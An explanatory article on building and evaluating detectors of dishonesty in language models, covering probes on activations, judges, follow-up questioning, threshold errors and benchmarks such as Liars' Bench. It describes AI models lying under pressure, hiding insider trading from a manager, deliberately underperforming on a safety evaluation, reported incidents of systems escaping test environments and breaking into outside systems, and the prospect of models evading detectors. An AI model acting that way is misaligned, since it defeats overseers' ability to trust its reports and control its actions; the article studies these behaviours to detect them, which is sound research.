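# Training AI systems to recognise honesty and dishonesty from labelled examples, and checking whether they can

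## What an honesty detector is and how it is scored

An honesty detector is a classifier that scores how likely a statement or reply is to be dishonest. Graciarena and colleagues trained one on human speech in 2006. Most recent work concerns language models, which are AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. In both cases, researchers usually collect statements, label each one "honest" or "dishonest", and train a classifier to predict the labels.

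Interest in honesty detectors has grown because developers now let language models act for long stretches with little supervision. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points to recent incidents in which such systems escaped their test environments, broke into the systems of companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. A reliable detector would let developers check a model's account of its own actions and aims. Researchers disagree about whether anyone has built one. A detector that does well in a test may be responding to dishonesty, or to something that accompanied dishonesty in its examples, such as an instruction to lie.

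### Honesty and accuracy

A speaker is honest when they say what they believe, and accurate when what they believe is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for AI systems, defining an honest system as one that states only what it believes and a truthful system as one that states only what is true. Honesty and accuracy can each occur without the other, so there are four combinations. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

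| | Honest reply | Dishonest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it is Canberra (accurate) | "Canberra": true and sincere | "Sydney": false, and a lie |
| Believes it is Sydney (inaccurate) | "Sydney": false, but an honest mistake | "Canberra": true by luck, and still a lie |

The last case looks odd, but Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly accept it, because their definition depends on whether the model believes its statement to be false. A fact-checker would get the whole bottom row wrong, because it would flag the mistake and pass the lie.

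Much of the research on detectors uses "lie" to mean a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Some authors also require an intent to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses more narrowly on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome.

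All of these definitions require a way to find out what a language model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They asked each model the same factual question three times in neutral terms, which is called belief elicitation. They also put the model in a situation that rewarded a false answer, and compared the two results. Across 27 models, those built with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). A test of factual correctness would have ranked the models by knowledge without detecting the lies.

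### Learning from labelled examples

Fitting a classifier to labelled examples is called supervised learning. Each example has an input and a label, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody gives the classifier a definition of lying, so it can use anything in the input that correlates with the label. This includes confounders, which are features that accompany dishonesty in the training examples but are not themselves dishonesty.

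Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, give a typical example. They took transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies by four open-weight models (models that anyone can download). In the part they trained on, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. There are 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts per model, built on about 450 statements. They trained their detectors on 70 per cent of the statements and tested them on the rest, so that a detector could not score well by memorising which statements had come with lies.

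### What detectors read

The simplest detector uses only text. It is usually a judge, a second language model instructed to assess whether a transcript contains a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge. The researchers removed any instruction to lie from the transcript but kept the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The judge rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as an accusation of lying. A judge doesn't need labelled lies, but researchers can also train one on them.

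Another approach is to ask the subject model, the model whose honesty is in question, follow-up questions after a suspect reply. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some concerned lying in general, some were plain factual questions such as "Is Venezuela located in Asia?", and some were close to nonsense. They asked each question immediately after the suspect reply, resetting the conversation between questions. They coded the answers as ones and zeros, and a classifier trained on 1,792 labelled examples used them to estimate the probability that the model had lied. The method assumes that a model answers such questions a little differently after lying.

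A researcher can also ask the subject model outright, but this kind of self-report can miss lies and produce false confessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie when they asked "Did you just lie?" Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, about four bad habits that it had never been trained to have, and it confessed to each of them on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the questions. A finer version of self-report ignores the model's answer and measures how much more probability the model assigns to an admission than to a denial. Developers can also train models to confess. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews work in which OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each answer and kept the reward for honesty separate from the reward for the task.

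The remaining kind of detector uses the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of rounds of calculation, called layers. Each layer updates a token's list based on the tokens before it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 of them for each token at each layer.

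A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations while the language model itself stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a way to study what the layers of a neural network do. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied it to simple true and false statements, such as claims that a city lies in a certain country, and read the activations at the full stop that ends the sentence. For honesty the procedure is the same. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations at the chosen layer and token, a linear probe computes

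$$p(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)}}$$

Each weight *w* sets how much one activation raises or lowers the total, and *b* shifts every total by the same amount. The fraction, called the logistic function, converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, with only two activations of 1.0 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and *b* = −0.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probe gives a probability of 0.73.

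Logistic regression finds the weights that minimise a total penalty, which is the sum of −log *p* for each labelled lie and −log(1 − *p*) for each honest reply. Confident mistakes add far more to the total than hesitant ones. The formula doesn't refer to honesty, so the weights encode whatever pattern in the activations best separates the two sets of examples.

These approaches are easy to combine. Cooney and colleagues built a probe that reads the subject model's activations as it answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" Its training examples included lies that the model then confessed and lies that it then denied, so a "no" could follow either a lie or an honest reply. The largest probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested is more elaborate, combining activations from six layers and many tokens.

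### Scores, thresholds and error rates

To turn a detector's scores into verdicts, someone has to pick a threshold and treat every reply that scores above it as a lie. The table shows an invented detector's scores for ten replies, five of them lies. The third column gives the scores in the setting where the detector's builders chose the threshold. The last column gives its scores for ten similar replies in another setting, where it ranks them in the same order but scores each one half as high.

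| Reply | Label | Score, first setting | Score, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lie | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| B | lie | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| C | lie | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| D | lie | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| E | honest | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| F | lie | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| G | honest | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| H | honest | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| I | honest | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| J | honest | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags A to E in the first setting. It catches four of the five lies, so its true-positive rate, also called recall, is 0.80. It wrongly flags one of the five honest replies, so its false-positive rate is 0.20. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, here (0.80 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.80. A detector that passes every reply has a balanced accuracy of 0.50 whatever the mix of lies and honest replies, whereas its plain accuracy is high when most replies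 are honest.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At 0.35 the detector catches all five lies but still wrongly flags E. At 0.60 it no longer flags E but misses F.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a detector's performance without choosing a single threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*). The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five lies and five honest replies make 25 pairs, and the detector orders every pair correctly except F and E, which gives an AUROC of 24/25, or 0.96.

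In the second setting, the order of the scores has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.96. But no score reaches the 0.50 threshold, so the detector flags nothing and its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would restore balanced accuracy to 0.90. However, finding that threshold requires labelled lies from the second setting, and someone who had plenty of those would have less need of the detector. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledged that some of their own experiments would have needed a different threshold, despite high AUROCs.

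Cooney and colleagues set the threshold of each trained detector so that it flagged 1 per cent of replies to ordinary requests. One detector was a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had introduced in 2025. On trivia questions where a prompt induced the model to lie, it had a median AUROC of 0.91 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85. On a model instructed to hide what it knew about the user's gender, AUROC fell to 0.68 and balanced accuracy to 0.50. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to conceal something, the figures were 0.75 and 0.52. In these last two settings, the probe still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not, but at the chosen threshold it classified them little or no better than chance.

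The way a threshold is calculated can also change the reported results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled across replies, instead of from one average score per reply. Correcting this lowered recall on a set of role-played lies from 96 to 73.2 per cent. It is safer to report both a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold and measures that do. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this for one of their probes, giving an AUROC of 0.995 along with 94 per cent recall and 3 per cent false positives at a fixed threshold.

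### The same kind of lie, or a new one

Researchers can calculate any of these measures from two very different tests. Testing on the same kind of example means holding back part of the original collection from training, as Goyal and colleagues did with 30 per cent of their statements. The questions are new to the detector, but the lies arise in the same way. Testing on a new kind means applying the detector, without retraining, to lies that arise differently.

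Detectors can do much worse on new kinds of lie than on the kind they were trained on. With the most data and full access to activations, the detectors that Goyal and colleagues built averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new kinds, models denied knowing an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report probes that scored above 0.95 on the kind of example they were trained on, but probes trained on plain true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. Detectors that read text have the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models on labelled lies and found that on new kinds they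 barely beat judges with no such training.

Some detectors work on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a detector using only lies that GPT-3.5 had been instructed to tell, and it reached AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00 on versions of the older GPT-3 that they had trained to lie without instruction. On sycophantic answers it scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, because it tended to rate honest replies as more suspicious than lies. The score rose to 0.74 when they gave the detector the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves.

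A low score on a new kind of lie has more than one possible cause. The detector may have learned a confounder that the new examples lack, the labels on the new examples may be wrong, or the new lies may differ from the old ones inside the model. A high score is ambiguous too, since two collections of lies can share a confounder. Researchers read this evidence in four main ways:

- Language models carry an internal signal of whether they believe what they are stating, and a detector with enough varied examples can read it.
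- Detectors learn surface cues that accompany lies in the training examples, and fail where those cues are missing.
- Nobody can yet label examples of AI deception with enough confidence to show whether a detector works.
- Honesty is not one thing, so a detector can only ever learn somebody's version of it.

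## The case that models carry a readable signal of honesty

Researchers who expect honesty detectors to work argue that when a language model reads or writes a statement, its activations depend partly on whether the model takes the statement to be true. If so, when a model lies, its activations mark the statement as false even as the model asserts it, and a probe can detect the mismatch. Labelled examples would then only have to help a classifier find a signal the model already computes, not teach it what dishonesty is.

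Much of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models far weaker than current ones. Most of it also concerns true and false sentences rather than lies. Later detectors still use its data and methods, though, and one of the main objections to them first arose in this earlier work.

### Probes for true and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a collection of 6,084 true and false statements that several later studies reused. It covers cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For the first five topics, they turned each row of a table of facts into a true sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false version by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. ChatGPT wrote the science facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

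They fed each statement to a language model, recorded the activations of one layer at the end of the sentence, and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the statement was true. Each classifier was trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about a topic such as cities. At the best layer, the classifiers averaged 71 per cent accuracy on OPT-6.7B, a model from Facebook, and 83 per cent on Llama 2 7B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking OPT directly whether statements were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave only 54 per cent.

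The classifier seems to detect more than how probable a sentence is. Azaria and Mitchell compared its scores with OPT's probabilities for a handful of sentences. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the shorter sentence more often. The classifier scored the first at 0.03 for truth and the second at 0.62.

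The results were weaker on sentences the model had written itself, which are the ones a lie detector has to judge. On 245 sentences by OPT, accuracy was between 56 and 64 per cent, depending on the layer. It reached 71 per cent only after the researchers used some of those sentences to choose a better threshold. Despite the paper's title, OPT's false sentences were mistakes rather than lies, because nothing in the experiment gave it a reason to deceive anyone.

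### The failure on negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these classifiers on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested them on negated sentences. For example, they changed "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The negation makes a true statement false, so a classifier that recognised truth should have labelled the two sentences differently.

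Accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent on the original science facts, depending on the layer, but fell to between 37 and 41 per cent on the negated ones. Scores that far below 50 mean the classifier often gave a sentence and its negation the same label. After Levinstein and Herrmann added the original science facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training examples, accuracy on the negated science facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

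They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. They also argued that labelled examples can't fully separate truth from properties such as being commonly believed.

### A direction for truth

Supporters of the readable-signal view responded by examining more closely how models represent truth. A token's activations at one layer are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. If a model represents truth linearly, the same direction leads from false statements towards true ones, whatever the topic.

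Marks and Tegmark looked for such a direction in three sizes of Llama 2. To find out where in the sentence to look, they gave the model the prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and had it complete the prompt with TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied activations from that run into the original one, one token and one layer at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the first sentence, including its full stop, made the model more likely to answer TRUE. This suggested that the model stores information about the whole statement there.

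Their simplest probe needs no fitting. It takes the average activations of the true statements, *μ*⁺, and subtracts the average of the false ones, *μ*⁻:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along *θ*. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, fits the boundary that best separates the two groups, and the direction it learns may tilt away from the truth direction to cancel out an unrelated feature.

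Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better when the training examples included both statements and their opposites. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95 per cent accurate on claims about the meaning of Spanish words. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary share no subject matter and little wording, so it is hard to see which surface cue could have carried over.

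Model size also mattered. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that larger models form more abstract representations, which would make the signal easier to read as models improve.

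They also changed the activations to see whether the model used the direction, because a probe can find information in the activations that doesn't affect what the model writes. They added *θ* to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and again let the model choose between TRUE and FALSE. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model called a false statement TRUE as confidently as it did a true one, or the reverse. With a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Directions from logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well.

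A control result from Marks and Tegmark complicates this. They also derived a direction from likely and unlikely text with no factual content. As a classifier, it did worse than chance on some collections, because a negated sentence such as "The city of Paris is not in France" has a likely ending but is false. Yet adding or subtracting that direction still shifted the model's verdicts, with scores of 0.70 and 0.54. They suggested that likelihood and truth nearly coincide in the Spanish statements used for this test, but left the question open. They also explicitly set deception aside, so their experiments support a signal for whether a simple statement is true, which is only one part of a signal for lying.

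### Separating truth from polarity

Marks and Tegmark showed that training on negated sentences helps, without settling why. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation. They call a sentence's polarity affirmative or negated, and they approximate its activations *a* as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here *μ* is the average for a set of sentences that share a topic and polarity. The label *τ* is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, *t*_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, *t*_P, points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

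"The sky is blue" is true and affirmative, so *τ* = +1 and *p* = +1. "The sky is not blue" is false and negated, so *τ* = −1 and *p* = −1. The product of *τ* and *p* is +1 for both sentences.

| Sentence | *τ* | *p* | *τp* | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | +1 | +1 | +1 | average + *t*_G + *t*_P |
| The sky is not blue | −1 | −1 | +1 | average − *t*_G + *t*_P |

Adding "not" reverses the *t*_G part and leaves the *t*_P part unchanged. One can think of *t*_P as tracking whether "sky" and "blue" belong together, which "not" doesn't affect. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature of this kind, which they called close association.

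The equation also shows how a classifier can fall below chance. Suppose a linear classifier's score rises by *g* for each step along *t*_G and by *h* for each step along *t*_P. After subtracting the average, a sentence scores *τ*(*g* + *ph*). In affirmative sentences *p* is always +1, so a true sentence scores *g* + *h*, and training on these sentences alone cannot separate the two directions. In negated sentences the score becomes *τ*(*g* − *h*), so false sentences score higher than true ones if *h* is larger than *g*. With *g* = 1 and *h* = 1.2, "The sky is blue" scores 2.2 and "The sky is not blue" scores 0.2, so the classifier labels both as true. Real activations scatter around the formula, and Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers were not linear, but mixing the two directions in this way would produce the kind of failure they saw.

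Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares, which fits the equation as closely as possible to the recorded activations. They then tested each direction on a topic they had left out. Classifying by *t*_G worked well for both affirmative and negated sentences, while classifying by *t*_P worked well for affirmative sentences but got nearly every negated one wrong, as the equation predicts. Two directions were still enough when they added sentences joined by "and" or "or". They found the same structure in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Google's Gemma 7B.

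They also tested their classifier on lies that a model produced itself after reading some scene-setting context. The first version of the paper, from July 2024, reports 95 per cent accuracy on these realistic lies and 94 per cent on simple true and false statements. In the version for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December, Bürger and colleagues report 82 per cent on realistic lies, 11 points better than an earlier method, and 95 per cent on simple statements. A further version of the abstract gives 94 per cent for both. The conference version's 82 per cent is the safer number to quote, and it is still evidence that a direction learned from plain statements carries over to some lies.

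*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) later estimated separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites, which complicates the idea of a single axis running from truth to falsehood. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), by Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues including Bürger, tested eight earlier probes and found that many fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

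### Lies that show in later answers

If lying changes a model's internal state, it may also change how the model behaves afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this with their unrelated yes-or-no questions. They counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model got the same question right when asked normally. In the conference version, they also required the model to have an incentive to give the false answer.

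The researchers trained the classifier on lies that GPT-3.5 had been instructed to tell, then applied it, without further training, to other models and to lies produced in other ways. Its scores on GPT-3 and on sycophantic answers were at opposite extremes, and most of its other scores fell between them.

| Test, with no retraining | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
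| Alpaca 7B told to lie | 0.88 |
| Vicuna 7B told to lie | 0.80 |
| Four versions of LLaMA 30B trained to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA 7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 in role-played scenes with a reason to lie | 0.76 |

The 52 role-played scenes come closest to the lies that worry developers, because nothing in them tells the model to lie. In one, GPT-3.5 plays a salesperson whose phone has a short battery life, and a customer asks about the battery. In the honest counterpart, the salesperson has no incentive to lie. An AUROC of 0.76 is well above chance, but given one lie and one honest reply, the classifier still rates the honest reply as more likely to be the lie about one time in four.

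Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for confounders that could explain the transfer. The classifier might have picked up after-effects of the prompt that ordered the lie, but it also worked on models that researchers had trained to lie and that received no such prompt. It might also have relied on the fact that a model told to lie goes on lying, and so answers "yes" when asked whether Venezuela is in Asia. A version of the classifier that used only factual questions did depend on this to some extent, scoring just 0.64 in the role-played scenes. A version that used only ambiguous or nonsensical questions, which have no right answer to lie about, scored 0.81. (Both versions used the probabilities of "yes" and "no".)

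In another check, the researchers replaced truthful models' correct answers with wrong ones before asking the follow-up questions. The classifier still gave a low probability of lying, so it was not simply reacting to false text in the conversation.

It is less clear what the detector did react to. Its score correlated strongly with how likely the model was to lie in its *next* replies (between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the type of question). It could flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so, and it could miss a lie if the model was then told to be truthful from that point on. This suggests that it detects whether the model is in a lying mode, which usually accompanies a lie, rather than whether a particular statement is a lie. The researchers said they did not fully understand why the method transferred so widely.

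### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

A truth probe shows whether a model represents a sentence as true, but a model can represent a sentence as false without being dishonest, such as when it quotes the sentence, corrects it or writes fiction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025).

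According to Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt the method, the training material pairs facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection with prompts that tell the model either to be honest or to deceive. The reply stops five words before the end of the fact. For example, "The Earth's tides are primarily caused by the gravitational pull of the moon" would stop at "caused by the". The text could still continue truthfully or falsely, so the words before the cut don't reveal whether the reply is honest. The probe learns from the activations of the last five tokens before the cut, at a single layer. It scores a new reply by averaging the scores of all its tokens.

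Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then applied the probe to Llama 3.3 70B in settings very different from these fragments. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, makes a trade using inside information and hides this from its manager. In another it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, and in a third it plays characters who have a reason to lie. Their headline result was that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. This was striking because a simple linear probe appeared to carry over from sentence fragments to elaborate deception.

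Cooney and colleagues could match that figure only by copying an error in the published code. The code set the threshold at the score that 1 per cent of individual tokens exceed, when it should have used the score that 1 per cent of replies exceed.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 honest replies. Of these, 98 have 200 tokens each, all with low scores, and two have five tokens each, all with high scores. The two short replies contribute only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so the top 1 per cent of tokens comes mostly from the long replies, and the threshold ends up low. Both short replies then exceed it, making the true false-positive rate 2 per cent instead of 1. A threshold that is too low also makes the probe catch more lies than it would at the stated error rate.

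Correcting the error lowered the figure for the role-playing test to 73.2 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly alter the share of lies caught. The correction weakens the case for relying on the probe to flag lies, since it would miss more than a quarter of them in that test. It weakens the claim that a signal exists less, because a detector guessing at random would catch only 1 per cent of lies at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and moving a threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks replies.

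Cooney and colleagues also updated the evidence by training separate detectors for 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters and testing them on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. Half of the prompts induced honesty, and the rest induced lies through pressure, role-play, direct instruction and other means. The linear probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 and reached 0.95 on several models. Pacchiardi and colleagues' method, retrained for each model, had a median of 0.81 and a best score of 0.94.

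All four detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. They see this as some evidence that a representation of honesty becomes more accessible as models improve, which fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama 2. However, these lies were prompted, and detection was much worse on models trained to conceal something. The linear probe's median also fell from 0.84 to 0.81 with more varied training pairs, which counts against the idea that only narrow training data limits such probes. The strongest recent evidence on the other side is the FIBS dataset of Hollinsworth and colleagues.

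### Why a signal might exist at all

Language models first learn by predicting text, and Azaria and Mitchell argued that keeping track of truth helps them do this, even though the internet contains plenty of falsehoods. "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to be followed by an explanation that people once believed this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of the other planets. A model that registers which sentence is false can therefore better predict what follows.

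Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed a linear encoding of truth emerging in a model small enough to analyse fully. They trained it on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so an early error made the next statement more likely to be false. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, its activations began to separate true statements from false ones along a line, and its predictions improved again. They found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

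Levinstein and Herrmann have doubts about existing probes, but they think a system built to predict words could have beliefs, because beliefs may be useful for predicting words. They consider whether a given model has beliefs to be mostly a question for experiments.

These arguments explain why a model would track whether a text is accurate, but a lie detector needs a signal that appears when the model itself says what it takes to be false. Supporters can point out that every lie involves the same mismatch between belief and statement, whether the motive is a sales target or an order from the user. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 lied much more reliably when it could think privately first. In their example prompts, the private thoughts include the fact that the capital of Spain is Madrid, followed by a decision to answer Berlin. The result fits the idea that a model draws on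 the truth in order to avoid stating it, although the examples had already shown the model those steps.

A lie also affects what the model writes next. GPT-3.5 stayed consistent with its lies in more than 80 per cent of follow-up questions, without being instructed to. To do this, a model has to carry forward some information about its false answer, which a probe or a set of follow-up questions might detect.

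Supporters also prefer activations to text. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* argues that a deceptive model can control its output, but that adjusting its internal state precisely would probably be much harder, much as people can control their words more easily than their pulse. The difficulty may depend on what a model has learned to hide. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models to evade the detectors, and list such training as an important next test.

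## The case that detectors learn surface cues instead

Every way of getting a model to lie also changes other things, such as how it words its reply. A classifier can learn those changes alone and still score close to 1 on lies produced the same way as its training examples. Researchers who think detectors do this expect them to fail on lies that arise in other ways, and they treat a high score on familiar lies as very weak evidence that a detector recognises lying.

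### Properties that fit the same labels

Levinstein and Herrmann gave a general version of the argument alongside their finding that truth classifiers failed on negated sentences. They start from a known problem in image recognition. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can learn to tell grass from sand, and it will then call a cow on sand a camel. More varied photographs fix this, because anyone can correctly label a cow on sand.

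Truth is harder to train a probe on, because researchers can label only sentences they are sure are true or false. That rules out "France is hexagonal", claims about moral responsibility, and forecasts of how a higher minimum wage would affect employment. Most of the true sentences that remain are also widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say. A probe that does well on the labelled sentences may have learned to detect truth, but it may equally have learned to detect whether a sentence is both true and commonly believed, is either true or stated in textbooks, or is accepted by scientists.

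Researchers can rule out some of these rival explanations. For example, they can test a detector on popular misconceptions, where the truth differs from what most people believe. But all such tests need sentences with reliable labels, so none can fully separate truth from what careful people agree on. Wrong labels add to the problem. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset labels "Humans have five senses" as true, which is at best debatable, and a probe for textbook content would match that label better than a probe for truth.

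Doing without labels doesn't solve the problem. Burns and colleagues (2022) had proposed training a probe on pairs made up of a sentence and its negation, requiring only that the two scores differ and add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that truth is not the only thing that meets this condition. For a sentence *x* and any property *P*,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

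A probe for "true and commonly believed" passes as easily as a probe for truth. On LLaMA 30B, the method produced probes that mostly detected whether a sentence contained a negation. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, although only about half of each group was true.

Even an accurate probe might not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his views. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a pattern of activations must also affect what the model does to count as a belief. Most tests of lie detectors don't check for such an effect, but Marks and Tegmark found that adding a truth direction changed a model's verdicts.

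The argument applies less directly to lies than to truth. A lie is usually defined as a statement that contradicts what the model says when nothing pushes it to lie, so researchers can label it without knowing the truth themselves. If a model says France is hexagonal when asked neutrally and denies it under pressure, the denial counts as a lie whether or not France is hexagonal. Researchers therefore don't have to rely on well-known facts, but a detector could learn to recognise something other than lying, because anything else that the pressure changes will also fit the labels.

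### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 replies, all written by the models under test and labelled by comparing them with what those models say without pressure. Its seven datasets differ in why the model lies and in whether it lies about the world or about itself.

The table covers six of the seven sets. It omits the one in which a specially trained model answers falsely whenever a trigger appears. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports these scores for the benchmark's main probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Kretschmar and colleagues trained that probe on the same statements produced under honest and under deceptive instructions.

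| Set | What counts as a lie | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Told to persuade the user of something about itself, the model contradicts its own established view | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | Told to deceive, it misjudges a statement it otherwise judges correctly | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | In a trading scene, it hides its use of inside information | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | Trained to know the user's gender and keep it secret, it denies knowing | 0.45 |
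| Harm-pressure choice | In a harmful context, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | It denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown it can answer | 0.12 |

The probe ranks lies well in the three sets where the prompt encourages lying. In the other three it does no better than chance, and in the last it nearly always rates the honest reply as more suspicious than the lie. We would expect this pattern from a probe that has learned how a model responds to an order to deceive. With a threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary replies, probes of this type had balanced accuracy near chance on most of the sets.

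Kretschmar and colleagues also tested a probe that reads a scripted "No" after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", and a judge that reads the transcript. The judge did best overall but could not detect the lies in the knowledge-report set, where a false "I don't know" can read exactly like an honest one. Only a probe trained on Liars' Bench detected them. The activations therefore differed in some way between the lies and the honest replies, and probes trained on other data had missed that difference.

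Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, got much the same result on another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, with different training lies. Five types of probe, including one that separates truth from polarity as Bürger and colleagues had proposed, scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on the knowledge-report set. A probe trained on half of that set scored about 0.95 on the other half. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the low-scoring probes had learned a feature that accompanies lies in the training data but honest replies in the knowledge-report set. Training on a more varied mixture of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions was not the best option for any of the four sets they tested.

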